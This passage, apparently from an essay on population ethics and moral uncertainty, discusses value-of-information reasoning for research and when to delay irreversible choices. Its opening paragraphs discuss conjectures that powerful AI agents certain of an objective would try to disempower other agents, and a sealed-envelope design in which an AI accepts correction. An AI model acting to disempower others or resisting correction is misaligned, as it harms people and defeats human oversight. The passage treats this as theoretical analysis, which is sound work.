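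Eckersley ends with two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will, in almost all cases, try to disempower other agents. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. Greaves and Ord's results are a reason to doubt the second. An agent that maximises expected moral value and has 1% confidence in the total view would act much like one that was certain of it, at least when enough lives are at stake.

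*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a related approach to AI safety. In its example, an AI is told that its objective is in a sealed envelope, so it has to guess and will accept correction. This works while somebody knows what the envelope contains, but population ethics has no agreed ranking to put in it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) uses Eckersley's argument, together with Arrhenius's theorem, rather than answering it.

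### When waiting pays

The remaining option is to wait for more research. MacAskill and colleagues apply the standard method for valuing information, in which the value of research is the expected gain from having its results when choosing. If no result would change the choice, the research has no value for that decision.

Their main example is a foundation with $10 million to spend. It can buy 100,000 years of healthy human life by preventing malaria, or move 380 million hens out of cages. Its leader is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value, and gives a 1% chance to the view that improving one hen's life is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If that view is right, the hen campaign is worth 3.8 million years, so its expected value is 38,000 years and malaria is the better choice. Learning the truth would be worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million. Research that may be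 wrong is worth less:

| How often the research gives the right answer | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| Always | $3.7 million |
| 90% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | Nothing |

At 70%, even a result in favour of the hens would raise the leader's confidence only from 1% to 2.3%, and malaria would still be the better choice.

The same reasoning applies to population ethics. Suppose two theories recommend different options and the stakes are the same under each. If you are 60% confident in one theory, a new argument can change your choice only if arguments of that kind are right more than 60% of the time. For Anna, who was 86% sure after the 1999 theorem that Quality Addition is false, they would have to be right more than 86% of the time. A theorem can therefore make further research less valuable to a person, even though it leaves the field as divided as before.

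MacAskill and colleagues suggest using past experience to estimate how likely a change of mind is. Specialists have made little progress on the main question. A government that decided in 1984 to wait until they agreed on a ranking would still be waiting. Individuals do change their minds, as Parfit did about lexical views, on which very good lives outrank any number of much less good ones, but they don't all move in the same direction. There has been more progress on narrower questions. Researchers have found that some people reject lives at level zero because they misunderstand what zero means, and that lexical views have to forbid tiny risks. They have also worked out when the average view behaves like a critical-level view.

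Given this record, the questions to work on now are those that could change a decision already due. For climate policy, these include whether the theories differ at all on the options, and whether future people's welfare is likely to exceed the critical levels people find plausible. Economists and demographers can make progress on both without an agreed theory. Theorems for limited populations, which Arrhenius and colleagues call a neglected area of study, also bear directly on which conditions matter for policy.

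Deciding which of Arrhenius's conditions is false can mostly wait for later AI labour, as can the search for theories with less objectionable implications, because few decisions due this year depend on either. Answering other questions may require facts that nobody can yet obtain. Philosophical Multicore gives the example of whether two identical copies of a mind have twice as much experience as one, which would affect how to count very large populations of similar lives.

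Some choices can't be undone, however, such as settling other planets under a fixed plan or giving a powerful AI system a permanent ranking of populations. The stakes are then so large that even a modest chance of changing our minds for good reasons may justify waiting. Delay also has a downside, which on the total view could be very large if waiting raises the risk of extinction. Making the first settlements small, or letting people revise the system's objectives, sacrifices less than postponing the whole project until philosophers agree.
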